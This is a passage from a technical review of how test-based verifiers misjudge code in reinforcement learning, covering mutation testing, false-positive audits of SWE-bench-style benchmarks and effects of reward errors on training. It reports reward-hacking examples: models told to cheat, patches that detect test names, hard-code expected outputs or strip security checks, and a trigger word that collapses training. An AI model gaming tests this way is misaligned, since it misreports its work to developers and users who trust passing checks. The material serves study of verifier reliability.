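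$$R = 3.0\,C + 1.0\,V + 0.4\,E + 0.2\,P$$

C is 1 if the patch is correct and 0 otherwise. V is the share of wrong patches that the test rejects, plus 0.5 if it rejects them all, minus a penalty if the test gives the wrong verdict on the policy's own patch. E and P reward choosing good places to edit and reproducing the bug before fixing it. The weights ensure that a correct patch always earns more than a wrong one, however good the test is.

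All three papers removed parts of their method to see what each contributed:

| System and measure | Full method | Part removed | Result without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIST-RL, mutants killed | 74.0% | Credit only for new kills | 65.1% |
| MIST-RL, tests per suite | 6.1 | Penalty for redundant tests | 14.2 |
| Ockhamareto, mutants killed | 49.9% | Separate credit for each test | 41.2% |
| Ockhamareto, mutants killed | 49.9% | Bonus for short suites | 40.0% |
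| Repair agent, accepted patches that are correct | 41.7% | Mutants | 29.5% |
| Repair agent, accepted patches that are correct | 41.7% | Mutants written by a language model | 35.0% |
| Repair agent, accepted patches that are correct | 41.7% | Rule that crashes don't count as kills | 33.0% |

The last row shows a problem with counting crashes as kills. Many mutants crash, and any test that runs the crashing code will fail, even if it checks nothing. Rewarding these kills gives the policy less incentive to write assertions.

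The repair agent also got better at fixing bugs. On 270 issues that weren't in its training data, it fixed 43.0% on the first try with the full reward, compared with 39.6% when the reward depended only on whether the patch was correct, a difference of about nine issues. Even with the full method, more than half of the patches its tests accepted were wrong.

### Mutating the outcome of a task

Many verifiers judge a result that isn't a program, such as a changed database or a completed form. A team can audit these verifiers by editing a correct result and checking whether the verifier still accepts it.

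Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, did this for two benchmarks. AppWorld has agents operate simulated everyday apps, and WorkArena has them fill in forms and place orders in business software. Abrich took correct runs and left out a step, changed a value, or added something the task didn't ask for. A separate check of the saved data, which does the same job as a kill witness, confirmed whether the edit had caused the wrong outcome. The check is needed because an app may ignore a repeated command, so the edit might not change the outcome.

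All the confirmed false positives came from additions. The two verifiers rejected 252 of the 261 runs with an omission or wrong value, and the other nine were harmless because the omitted field already contained the right value by default.

In one AppWorld task, the agent must send payment requests to coworkers who haven't paid for a dinner. The tests match requests to people but don't count the requests, so a run that requests payment from somebody twice passes. Repeating the last command on 48 tasks produced six confirmed false positives, all from two task templates. A test that counts the new records rejected all six and accepted the six correct runs.

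WorkArena has a safeguard against unrequested changes, but it stores the warning in the web page, so the warning is usually lost when submitting the form loads a new page. The verifier accepted all 36 valid test runs in which Abrich filled in an extra field and graded the form after submission. Grading after every field caught many of these changes, but not a text field filled in just before submission. When Abrich stored the warning outside the page, the verifier rejected all 12 runs with unrequested changes and accepted all 12 correct ones.

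Abrich read the verifiers' code first and designed the edits to find weaknesses, so these counts don't estimate how often the verifiers make mistakes. Only 36 of the 84 planned pairs of WorkArena runs were usable. The gaps could still affect training, because three published methods, including *Explore More, Drift Less*, train on AppWorld tasks that include the dinner template and would give the double charge full reward. Agents do sometimes repeat payment requests unprompted. In older AppWorld runs on other tasks, 29 of the 249 runs that made a payment request repeated the command, although all 29 failed their tests.

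Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains*, edited outcomes in ways that should pass as well as ways that should fail. Their tasks ask an agent to reproduce the behaviour of scientific software, and the verifier compares the agent's output with the original's. After adjusting the verifier until it handled 35,873 development cases correctly, they fixed its settings and tried 1,200 new cases from 100 tasks:

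| | Cases | Wrong verdicts | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid outputs | 400 | 6 rejected | 1.5% |
| Invalid outputs | 800 | 3 accepted | 0.4% |

All six false negatives involved three-dimensional shapes. The verifier rejected 6 of 24 valid shapes (25%) because the same surface can be divided into triangles in different ways. The overall error rate does not show this higher rate for three-dimensional shapes.

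Two people then judged 200 of the cases without seeing the verdicts. Against their final judgments, the verifier's false positive and false negative rates were both 2%. The labels the team had assigned in advance were also wrong in 2% of cases, so the audit can't reliably measure error rates much below that.

The grading program can also be mutated to find out whether its own tests would detect a broken check. Hill took a program that checks evidence files and deleted, one at a time, the 112 statements that let it refuse a file. In 75 cases, every test still passed. Fixing four known bugs and adding tests for them barely changed the share of deletions detected, from 37 of 112 to 39 of 119. Writing a test for each refusal raised it to 112 of 119. These figures come from one person's own software, but the same procedure would work on a training verifier. A team could delete the step that restores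 the trusted tests and see whether any test fails.

### Do artificial faults stand for real ones?

Mutants are useful only if a test suite that kills them also tends to reject the mistakes people and models actually make. Huang and colleagues cite earlier research that found a strong relationship between mutation scores and the detection of real faults. Such a relationship can be partly due to suite size, since longer suites tend to both kill more mutants and find more real faults.

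More direct evidence comes from test writers that learn from mutants and then face real wrong programs. Huang and colleagues tested their models on CodeContests with incorrect programs submitted by people:

| Training of the test writer | Mutants killed, library functions | Wrong human submissions rejected, CodeContests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5% | 11.6% |
| Basic reward only | 18.9% | 10.0% |
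| MIST-RL | 31.3% | 32.4% |
| Ockhamareto | 49.9% | 44.6% |

The ranking is nearly the same in both columns, although the models never trained on human mistakes. But much of the gain may come from writing more valid tests. On CodeContests, the reference solution passed only 13.8% of the untrained model's tests, compared with 61.5% of Ockhamareto's. Almost four in ten of Ockhamareto's tests would still reject a correct program, so a training team would need to filter them with the reference gate.

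SWE-ABS gives similar evidence for repository tasks, since its tests for altered gold patches also rejected patches from real agents.

However, tests with higher mutation scores are not always much better at identifying correct programs. Zhu and colleagues used generated tests to choose the best of several candidate programs for each of the 164 HumanEval+ problems. The mutation score of MIST-RL's tests was 28.5 points higher than that of CodeRM-8B's, but they led to a correct choice on only five more problems with ten candidates, and only two more with 20. Tests from Qwen3-14B, a larger model, also had a higher mutation score than CodeRM-8B's (58.7% against 45.5%), but led to a correct choice on ten fewer problems with 20 candidates.

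Mohsin and colleagues measured how well their trained test writer rejects wrong patches from increasingly unfamiliar sources:

| Source of the wrong patches | Rejected |
|---|---|
| The same mutation rules as in training | 91% |
| Mutation rules not used in training | 84% |
| A language model not used in training | 79% |
| Real repair attempts by other systems | 74% |

Tests that kill mutants therefore also reject many real mistakes, but a noticeably smaller share of them than of mutants. The size of the last drop is uncertain because the same paper also reports a rejection rate of 87.4% on a similarly described set of real repair attempts.

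Mutation scores are therefore better for comparing test suites and finding gaps in them than for predicting how many real mistakes will pass. If a mutant survives a suite but a known input exposes its fault, the suite has a gap, whether or not the fault is realistic.

### Why the score doesn't give the false-positive rate

In Mohsin and colleagues' table, tests that killed 91% of mutants accepted 26% of the real wrong patches, not the 9% that the mutation score might suggest. A suite's false-positive rate can't be inferred from its mutation score in this way, because the mutants may differ from the wrong code that the policy writes.

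Suppose we can sort wrong programs into types of fault. If a share w of the policy's wrong submissions has faults of type k, and the suite misses a share m of that type, then

$$\text{false-positive rate} = \sum_k w_k m_k$$

One minus the mutation score is the average of the tests' miss rates for each type of fault, weighted by that type's share of the mutants. The false-positive rate averages the same miss rates, but weights them by each type's share of the policy's wrong programs. KernelBench's official check, for example, misses 8.7% of arithmetic faults and 78.6% of precision faults. If a policy's wrong kernels had only arithmetic faults, the false-positive rate would be 8.7%. If half had precision faults instead, it would be about 44%. The mutation score would be the same in both cases because the mutants would not change.

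Suppose 90% of the wrong kernels have arithmetic faults and 10% have precision faults. The check then accepts about 16% of the wrong kernels, and half of the accepted ones have precision faults. Training can make precision faults more common, which would raise the false-positive rate while the mutation score stayed the same.

Even this calculation assumes that the policy's faults are as hard to detect as mutants of the same type. They may be easier, because a mutant differs from a correct program in one place, while a policy's wrong program may fail on almost every input. They may also be harder, because the lower-median program isn't a small edit of the correct one, and a policy that misreads a task can write a consistent solution to a different problem.

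A perfect score on a small number of mutants is weak evidence even about other mutants. If a suite kills all of M mutants drawn independently from the same source, the 95% upper limit on the share it would miss is

$$1-0.05^{1/M}$$

In one of Mohsin and colleagues' examples, a test catches all eight mutants (altered versions) of a patch. If those mutants were drawn independently, the test could still miss up to 31% of such mutants, at 95% confidence. If it had caught all of 100 mutants, that limit would be about 3%.

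The mutation score also doesn't measure how a suite treats correct submissions. A suite that rejects every program kills every mutant, but its J is 0. Mohsin and colleagues' trained tests rejected 22% of correct alternative patches, which their mutation scores don't show. To estimate J for a policy, a team needs to run the suite on correct and wrong programs that the policy wrote, and needs a reliable way to tell which programs are correct.

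## False-positive audits: searching for wrong programs that pass

A *false-positive audit* looks for wrong programs among those that have already passed the tests, whereas a mutation score measures how well the tests catch planted faults. The audited programs come from a policy or from a model told to cheat. Two audits of DeepSWE, one of the repository benchmarks, put the share of wrong programs at 0.9% and 43.5%, so the result depends heavily on what an audit counts and how.

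### Three error rates

Suppose a policy makes ten attempts at each of 100 tasks, and 10% of its submissions are correct. The tests accept 98% of the correct submissions and 5% of the wrong ones:

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 98 | 45 | 143 |
| Rejected | 2 | 855 | 857 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The false-positive rate is 45 out of 900, or 5%. The *wrong-pass share*, the share of accepted programs that are wrong, is 45 out of 143, or about 31%. So nearly a third of the rewards go to wrong programs, even though the tests reject 95% of them. As in the earlier example with 2,000 rollouts, the share is high because few submissions are correct.

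Audits also report a *hackable-task rate*, the share of tasks on which the tests accept at least one wrong program. This rate can't be calculated from the table. It is 45% if the 45 wrong passes are on 45 different tasks, but 5% if they are all on five tasks, with nine on each.

The hackable-task rate also depends on how thoroughly auditors search for wrong programs that pass. If every wrong program had an independent 5% chance of passing, ten wrong attempts per task would find a false positive in 40% of tasks, and 100 attempts would find one in 99%. No finite test suite rules out every wrong program, so the measured rate depends on both the tests and the attacker.

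### How many submissions to check

The rule for how many reruns it takes to see a flaky test fail also applies here. If an audit runs n independent wrong submissions through the verifier and none passes, the false-positive rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This upper bound is 5% after 60 rejections and 1% after 300.

Medical researchers use the same rule when a drug trial finds no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* says that reviewers should also ask how thoroughly the trial's investigators looked for them. The same applies to code audits. When an audit of 300 passing submissions finds none wrong, the wrong-pass share is at most about 1% if the auditors recognise every wrong program, but the limit rises to about 2% if they recognise only half.

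The usual standard error for a proportion, the square root of p(1 − p)/n, is 0 when p is 0, which wrongly implies that the audit proved the tests never make a mistake. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against approximations of this kind with fewer than a few hundred data points.

Submissions for the same task are rarely independent, because they face the same tests and often contain the same mistake. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how much this can matter. On a reading test where many questions share a passage, the standard error was three times as large once the calculation allowed for the grouping. A common correction, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of language models' cultural values, cites from survey research, divides the sample size by

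$$1+\rho(m-1)$$

where m is the number of submissions per task and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. Take 300 wrong submissions, ten for each of 30 tasks. If ρ is 0.5, they are worth about 55 independent ones, so after 300 rejections the upper limit is 5.5% and not 1%. An audit with no false positives can't estimate ρ, because every outcome is the same. The cautious choice is to count only the 30 tasks, which gives a limit of about 10%.

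What an audit measures also depends on how it samples submissions. A random sample of all passing submissions directly estimates the share that are wrong. Sampling one submission per task avoids correlation between submissions for the same task, but it gives a task the policy passed once as much weight as one it passed a hundred times.

### From a passing program to a confirmed error

Most audits follow the same four steps:

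1. Collect passing submissions from the policy or an attacker.
2. Run each submission and the reference solution on new inputs, and record where they differ.
3. Decide whether each difference violates the task.
4. Save a test that the reference passes and the submission fails, so that other people can check the verdict and the verifier can use the test later.

`keeps_duplicates` differs from the reference on `[4, 9, 9]`. Its output is wrong because the task says "distinct", so that input becomes a new test. The function also differs from the reference on `[7, 7]`, but if the task description doesn't cover such lists, that difference isn't evidence that the function is wrong.

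The comparison in step 2 requires few resources and is largely automatic. Audits differ in step 3, which has a large effect on the result.

### Most differences don't settle the question

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, audited 877 passing patches that three coding agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. They first ran the rest of each project's existing tests, because the benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed in their own fix. This exposed 68 wrong patches, or 7.8%.

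They then built PatchDiff, which searches for inputs on which a patch and the gold patch behave differently. It traces which functions lead to the changed code, picks up to ten of them, and has a language model write ten test files for each. If a new test fails on both patches, the model gets two chances to repair it. PatchDiff runs each surviving test 20 times on both patches and keeps it only if it passes every time on one patch and fails at least once on the other.

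That last rule removes many flaky tests but not all. Suppose two patches behave identically and a test fails at random 5% of the time. The test has about a 46% chance of passing 20 times on one patch and failing at least once on the other. Requiring 20 failures on the other patch would be safer, but it would also discard tests that expose an intermittent bug.

PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%. The researchers inspected 77 of these by hand:

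| Verdict | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 22 | 28.6% |
| Correct | 4 | 5.2% |
| Impossible to decide | 51 | 66.2% |

One of the wrong patches was for a bug in SymPy. In a mode that delays calculations, creating an ordinary point raised an error with the message that imaginary coordinates are not permitted. The gold patch corrected the faulty check. The agent's patch turned the check off in that mode, which removed the error but also allowed points that do have imaginary coordinates. Half of the 22 wrong patches similarly fixed the reported problem but broke something else.

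One agent patch, whose correctness was left undecided, fixed an error that occurred when users saved a Matplotlib figure to a file. When the figure is reloaded, its link to its drawing surface is empty with the agent's patch but available with the gold patch. The issue doesn't specify which behavior is right, and neither the researchers nor the agent could have worked it out.

If the sample is typical, about 11% of all passing patches were wrong, including those that only the project's own tests exposed. If every undecided patch were also wrong, the figure would be about 31%. An audit should report its undecided cases separately because a single percentage doesn't show this range.

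Adjudication rules can also have errors that show up only later. In Zhang's audit of MBPP programs, the share of suspicious passes judged to be wrong fell from 69% to 48% as the rules improved. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes generated tests that exposed wrong programs but also required correct ones to handle inputs outside the problem's limits. The paper notes that when new tests reject many solutions labeled correct, either the tests are wrong or all those solutions share a bug. On one contest problem, new tests cut the acceptance rate from 20% to 3% for wrong programs, but also from 100% to 81% for supposedly correct ones. Manual inspection suggested that the original tests had missed many of the problem's subtleties.

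### Asking a model to cheat

The agents in the PatchDiff study were trying to solve their tasks. Rajan instead had language models write patches meant to pass the tests of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks without solving the issues. The attacking model could read the issue, the first 30 lines of the gold patch and the fail-to-pass tests before proposing up to three patches. Rajan compared every passing patch with the gold patch, first as text and then by running both on 6 to 12 inputs written by another model.

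A task counted as hackable if some passing patch behaved differently from the gold patch on any of these inputs. A stricter count included only inputs that the issue describes. These are the results in the November 2026 version of the paper:

| Attacker | Hackable, any input | Hackable, inputs from the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (average of three runs) | 57.8% | 21.8% |
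| Claude Sonnet 5.5 without the gold patch (average of three runs) | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The tests are the same in every row, so the differences come entirely from the attacker and what it could see. More attempts also raise the rate. Sonnet 5.5 found 28 or 29 hackable tasks in each run, and 35 (71%) in the three runs combined.

Some of the patches cheat. One applies its fix only when called by either of two named test functions. Another returns the exact bytes that the test expects, whatever the input. Others look like honest attempts but fix only part of the problem. For example, a patch for comparing software versions handles "1.14dev", the case in the issue, but still crashes on "1.14rc1". Sonnet 4's rate was 16.3% when counting only the patches that a human reader called hacks, but nobody read Sonnet 5.5's patches in this way.

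Comparing exploits with the gold patch matters because attackers often solve the task by accident. When Sonnet 5.5 couldn't see the gold patch, 28 of its 91 passing "exploits" (31%) were identical to it apart from formatting, compared with 6 of 141 (4%) when it could. If a bug needs a one-line fix, the shortest patch that passes is probably that line, and the model may remember the fix from its training data. The June 2026 version of the paper lacked this check and reported 28.6% for Sonnet 4, but three of the 14 tasks counted as hackable had passed only with the real fix.

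The sample is narrow, since all 49 tasks come from the beginning of the dataset and from two of its 12 projects, Astropy and Django. A policy in training cannot access the gold patch, so the 32.0% is more relevant to ordinary reinforcement learning than the 57.8%.

Rajan also checked whether weak tests had raised public scores. Of 134 submissions to the SWE-bench leaderboard, 130 did better on the 28 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 had hacked in its first run than on other tasks of the same difficulty, by an average of 28.6 percentage points. All 134 attempted the same 49 tasks, so their results aren't independent evidence. The hacked tasks are also, by definition, tasks that the attacker could pass. Compared with random sets of other passable tasks, the gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.09). With all three runs combined, there is modest evidence that weak tests raise scores even after accounting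 for this (p = 0.014).

### Wrong fixes in training data

An attack shows that wrong code can pass the tests. To find out how often wrong code had actually been rewarded, Rajan examined the training data of SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model. Its developers trained it to imitate 5,016 attempts at SWE-smith tasks, with each attempt selected because its patch had passed the tests. These tasks are made by planting bugs in working projects.

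Rajan checked 873 patches from 12 projects, one per task, leaving out any that matched the gold patch as text. The number of suspected errors shrinks at each step, and the 169 patches mentioned earlier are what remained after the second:

| | Patches | Share of 873 |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves differently on some input | 530 | 60.7% |
| Behaves differently on an input the issue describes | 169 | 19.4% |
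| Judged wrong by at least one of two models | 92 | 10.5% |
| Judged wrong by the first model | 60 | 6.9% |
| Judged wrong by both models | 56 | 6.4% |

The headline figure is 6.9%, but it ranges from 6.4% to 10.5% depending on the reviewer. A third reviewer agreed with the first on 90% of a random sample of 40 cases, but it was a new copy of the first one's model, so the agreement is weaker evidence than the 90% suggests. The shared probes are another limit, because if they miss a difference, no reviewer sees that patch. The 6.9% would fall slightly if patches that matched the gold patch were counted as correct.

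One of the 60 wrong fixes recognised the random seeds used by the tests and looked up the answers in a table. Another removed the security checks from a login service. A third loaded only 400 of the 589 components it should have loaded.

The same method gave 5.4% on 485 patches from R2E-Gym, another training set. A stricter review of 384 successful attempts from Nvidia's Open-SWE-Traces found nine wrong fixes, or 2.3%. Another eight were judged wrong by only one of two screening models, and counting them would raise the figure to 4.4%.

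### Turning a confirmed error into a better test

A team that finds a wrong patch will want a test that rejects it. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write such tests for the hackable tasks and ran them on the gold patches. Of the 105 tests that produced a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the gold patch. One required a function that encodes HTML characters to decode them. Another passed the same argument twice, which is an error in Python.

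The reference gate removes these tests, but some of the remaining ones reject nothing. Rajan asked a language model to judge whether each test would block the wrong patch it was written for, then ran the tests to check. Across four versions of the procedure, execution could settle 61 of the judge's positive verdicts, and 30 of those were wrong. In 14 cases the test failed on the gold patch, and in the other 16 it passed on both patches. With the gate in place, 16 of 42 such verdicts (38%) were still wrong.

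The errors add up across a task because a repair has to block every known exploit. In the run without the gate, the judge classified seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one of those repairs.

Rajan's own scripts had two faults that produced no error message. One script was meant to load the patches that the new tests should block, but a later experiment had overwritten the file, so 19 of the 20 target patches were not the ones confirmed in the audit. Another script ran the tests even when only part of a patch could be applied.

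A later repair counts only if the new test, when run, passes on the reference and fails on the wrong patch. Rajan obtained such tests for 290 of the 324 wrong fixes eventually confirmed in the SWE-smith data, and for all nine in Nvidia's. Each repair closes only a known gap. Engineers spent 404 hours producing SWE-bench Pro V2, repairing or retiring 480 of the benchmark's 731 tasks. Sonnet 5.5 still found a hack on 23 of 100 sampled tasks, including a query-rewriting program that was just a table of the 16 queries in the tests.

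### One audit for every passing attempt

In the largest of these audits, Yao and colleagues used their system, TestJack, to examine 4,487 passing attempts by recent models on five benchmarks. They refuted 1,545 of them (34.4%).

An auditing agent based on GPT-5.5 handles one attempt at a time. It sets up three copies of the project, one with the submission, one with the reference solution and one with no changes. The unchanged copy shows which tests pass without any fix and therefore provide no evidence about the submission. The agent splits the task description into requirements and notes which of them the tests cover. Then it looks for code in the submission that the tests never run, signs of hard-coded answers, and changes to the code that no test detects. For each suspected error, it writes a test that must fail on the submission and pass on the reference.

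A second agent reviews these tests, with instructions to treat the task description as the only authority on what the program must do and to reject any test that demands more. TestJack refutes an attempt if it fails at least one accepted test.

One refuted attempt was for Navidrome, a music server. The task was to store the paths of all of an album's image files, and the description explicitly requires a new database column. The only graded test checks that the program detects a file called `cover.jpg` when it scans a folder. The submission detects the file but never creates the column, so it has nowhere to store the path. TestJack's new test checks for the column after the database has been updated. Most differences are harder to judge than this one.

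The counts for the five benchmarks also allow a rough estimate of the false-positive rate. The last column below assumes that every attempt the original tests rejected was wrong, and that TestJack's verdicts are right:

| Benchmark | Attempts | Passed | Refuted | Share of passes refuted | Implied false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 6,236 | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% | 27% |
| SkillsBench | 85 | 55 | 10 | 18.2% | 25% |
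| SWE-Marathon | 79 | 28 | 15 | 53.6% | 23% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1,000 | 805 | 61 | 7.6% | 24% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 1,462 | 751 | 219 | 29.2% | 24% |

The tests in SWE-bench Verified seem to accept wrong attempts about as often as the other benchmarks' tests do, even though a far smaller share of its passes was refuted. That share is low mainly because the model solved most of the tasks, which left few wrong attempts to accept. The true false-positive rate could be higher than 24%, since OpenAI found that many tests in SWE-bench Verified reject correct solutions.

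### How far to trust the reviewer

Each TestJack refutation comes with a test that anybody can rerun, an advantage over a language model's unsupported opinion. Running the test shows that the submission and the reference behave differently. The reviewer still has to judge whether the task required the reference's behaviour, and Yao and colleagues don't compare its labels with human ones.

TestJack tries to separate the submission's faults from those of the description. If the description never states a requirement and more than half of the models ignore it in most of their passing attempts, TestJack attributes the fault to the description and doesn't refute the attempt. For instance, one task adds a flag that shows whether a text display is "following the end" of the text. When the display is at the end but automatic scrolling is off, the reference sets the flag to false, while all 30 audited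 attempts set it to true. The description supports either reading and would need one more sentence to settle the question.

This rule uses the models' behaviour as evidence of what a reader could be expected to infer. But if most models skip an obvious but unstated safety check, programs that omit it aren't counted as wrong, and the wrong-pass share comes out too low.

A reduced version of TestJack gives some idea of how stable the verdicts are. It first writes tests for requirements that the existing suite neglects, then audits up to three randomly chosen attempts per task and runs any resulting tests on all the others. On one web-cookie task, 42 attempts had passed. The first stage refuted 11 of them, and tests from three audits refuted another 13. One of those audit tests caught an attempt that lost the "secure" flag when it imported a cookie, and so sent the cookie over an unencrypted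 connection.

On three of the benchmarks, this version found 72% of the errors the full audit found, at 15% of the cost. SWE-ABS, which generates its tests without seeing any submissions, found 10%. So a team that can afford only a few audits per task should still look at real submissions.

However, the cheaper version, which uses the same model, refuted 1,863 attempts, and the full audit had refuted only 49% of them. The other 947 or so had survived an individual audit. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to vague task descriptions. It could also mean that the full audit missed many real errors, in which case 34.4% is too low.

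### Why these rates can't be ranked

| Audit | Programs from | What counts as an error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajan, attack | Sonnet 5.5, told to cheat | Task with a passing patch that behaves differently from the gold patch | 57.8% of 49 tasks |
| Rajan, training data | Successful attempts used for training | Differs on an input from the issue, and a model judges it wrong | 6.9% of 873 patches |
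| Rajan, DeepSWE leaderboard | Five leading models | Differs on a stated requirement, and three model reviews call it wrong | 0.9% of 1,344 patches |
| Wang and colleagues | Three coding agents | People judge it wrong, extrapolated from a sample | About 11% of 877 patches |
| Yao and colleagues | Recent models from three companies | Fails a new test that a model accepts | 34.4% of 4,487 attempts |

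The 57.8% is a share of tasks and the other figures are shares of passing programs, so the table doesn't show that the tests in the first row are the worst. Audits with the same denominator are also hard to compare, because a better policy lowers the share of passing programs that are wrong even if the tests stay the same.

The two DeepSWE figures depend heavily on adjudication. Rajan found that 542 of the 1,344 leaderboard patches, or 40%, behaved differently from the reference on a requirement stated in the task, which is close to the 43.5% that TestJack refuted. Two screening models both classified 47 of the 542 as wrong, but a strict final review of those 47 confirmed only 12, judged 20 harmless and left 15 undecided. TestJack counts a patch as refuted when one reviewer accepts one failing test.

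Adjudication may not explain the whole gap, because Rajan also used a later version of the benchmark and patches from other models, and left out tasks whose tests already had a repair. Nobody has run both procedures on the same patches, so we don't know how many of TestJack's refutations would be upheld under Rajan's review, or how many real errors were dismissed in that review.

To find out which of two test suites is better, a team would need to grade the same submissions with both, search for errors the same way, and use the same reviewers without telling them which suite had accepted each program. People should also judge a random sample of the differences, including some the model reviewers dismissed. Otherwise, a lower count of false positives could come from a more lenient reviewer rather than a stricter test suite.

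## What verifier errors do to training

Audits count the wrong programs that earned a reward, but they can't show whether those rewards made the trained model worse. The effect depends largely on the kind of error. Random errors mostly slow learning. Persistent errors did no measurable harm in one careful experiment and apparently did clear harm in another. In a third, researchers designed the errors so that the policy could always trigger them, and training destroyed the model's ability.

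### Why random errors shrink the signal

Let r be 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one, and let r̃ be the reward that the verifier gives. If f is the false-positive rate and n the false-negative rate, a wrong program earns f on average and a correct one earns 1 − n. One formula covers both cases:

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r] = f + (1-f-n)\,r = f + J\,r$$

With the earlier example's error rates of 15% and 5%, the expected reward is 0.15 + 0.80r.

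GRPO then subtracts the group's mean reward. If r̄ is the share of correct programs in the group, that mean is f + Jr̄ on average, and the difference is

$$(f + J r_i) - (f + J\bar r) = J\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

The false-positive rate cancels because it adds the same amount to every program's expected reward. This leaves the signal from a perfect verifier multiplied by J. In the group with three correct programs out of eight, rewards from a perfect verifier are 0.625 above the mean for correct programs and 0.375 below it for wrong ones. With J = 0.8, these distances shrink to 0.50 and 0.30 on average.

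As before, this assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the program is correct. Real test suites break this assumption, because they always accept some wrong programs and always reject others.

Dividing by the standard deviation complicates the result, because verifier errors also change how much the rewards vary. In a large group, the share of programs that pass is q = f + Jr̄, the standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)), and the expected gap between the advantages of correct and wrong programs is J divided by that. For the example verifier, this gives:

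| Correct programs in the group | Gap, perfect verifier | Gap, example verifier | Share of the gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.05 | 2.19 | 22% |
| 40% | 2.04 | 1.60 | 79% |
| 99% | 10.05 | 3.42 | 34% |

On a hard task, a perfect verifier passes only the rare correct program, but a verifier with false positives also passes some wrong ones, which makes the correct program harder to distinguish. False negatives cause the same problem on an easy task, where the rare wrong program fails alongside some correct ones. A verifier with J = 0.8 can therefore lose much more than a fifth of the signal on the hardest and easiest tasks.

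Rad and colleagues use this gap to predict the course of training. If p is the share of wrong programs among those the policy writes for a task, η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, their simplest model gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

In Rad and colleagues' analysis, the effect of verifier errors depends on J, the verifier's true positive rate minus its false positive rate. Wrong programs become rarer during training if J is positive and take over if it is negative. At J = 0, training favors neither correct nor wrong programs. At J = 0.5, the policy needs roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect verifier but eventually becomes equally good.

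### What happens when researchers flip verdicts

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on Python tasks and corrupted the verdicts at random. Accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, as predicted.

The runs lasted only two passes through the data, so slower learning also meant a lower final score. Gupta and Joshi report that the model reached 20.8 with a clean verifier. At J = 0.3, it reached 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

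The formula may explain why false positives do more harm here. If 20% of the programs are correct and J is 0.3, the gap in advantage is 1.26 when all the errors are false negatives and 0.70 when they are all false positives. The gap is smaller with false positives because so many wrong programs pass that passing is weak evidence of correctness. For a policy that already solves most of its tasks, false negatives would do more harm.

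Errors with the same J can also do different amounts of damage depending on how they are spread across groups. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner and colleagues flipped some verdicts at random while training on code. According to Gupta and Joshi, flipping all the verdicts in up to 15% of groups left the best validation score within 2 points of the clean run. Flipping 10% of individual verdicts instead lowered the score by 3.0 to 4.7 points, although J was higher (0.8, against 0.7 with 15% of groups flipped).

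A likely explanation is that flipping individual verdicts creates false advantages in groups whose verdicts all agree, while flipping the whole group does not. If eight correct programs all pass and the verifier flips the whole group, they all fail, and every advantage is still zero. If it flips each verdict independently with probability 10%, there is a 57% chance that at least one of the eight changes. A single change has the same effect as the lost sandbox in the earlier group of eight correct programs. These false advantages average out over many groups, but they add noise to every update.

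The effect of verifier errors also depends on the model being trained. In mathematics experiments by Lv and colleagues, also covered by the survey, flipping the rewards for 40% of the questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's final score only from 75.85% to 72.02%. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J is still 0.4 and the theory predicts at worst slow learning.

### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

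Egashira and colleagues built systematic errors into verifiers and used them to train models on arithmetic tasks. Gupta and Joshi report that when the verifier accepted wrong answers containing the word "python", the model's success rate on one try fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean verifier. When the verifier instead accepted wrong answers that opened with "Certainly", the success rate levelled off at 64.3%. Random errors in the same experiments mostly delayed learning, though one model also finished with a lower success rate when the verifier rejected half of the correct answers.

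J measured before training would not have predicted the collapse. Suppose that at first one wrong answer in 1,000 contains the trigger. The false-positive rate is then 0.1%, and if the verifier makes no other errors, J is 0.999. Once every answer contains the trigger, the verifier accepts everything and J falls to 0.

The damage depended on how often the untrained model produced the trigger and how much extra reward the trigger brought. Training can't reinforce a trigger that the model never writes. One trigger that worked only half the time did not come to dominate the model's outputs either, because it earned too little reward compared with solving the task.

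A gap in ordinary tests usually works differently from the word "python". `keeps_duplicates` passes one badly tested task and would fail most others. On the task it passes, it gets the same reward as the correct program, so a policy that can already write the correct program gets no extra reward by switching. Whether such gaps still harm a policy is an empirical question.

### An experiment with MBPP's own tests

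Zhang ran the experiment on the errors that occur naturally in MBPP's tests, and preregistered the main comparison and how to judge it before collecting the data. Zhang trained each model in two ways that differed only in the tests behind the reward. The "leaky" version used MBPP's few original tests, and the "hardened" version used only the additional tests from MBPP+. Each version was run with five random seeds, and every run trained for 400 steps on the same 250 tasks.

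Before training, Zhang measured each task's leakiness (the share of passing programs that fail the additional tests) on 16 programs from the untrained model. This audit predicted well which tasks would reward false positives during training. For the main model, the rank correlation between a task's leakiness and the share of its rewards that went to false positives was 0.80, where 1 means the rankings match exactly. Controlling for task difficulty lowered the correlation only to 0.79.

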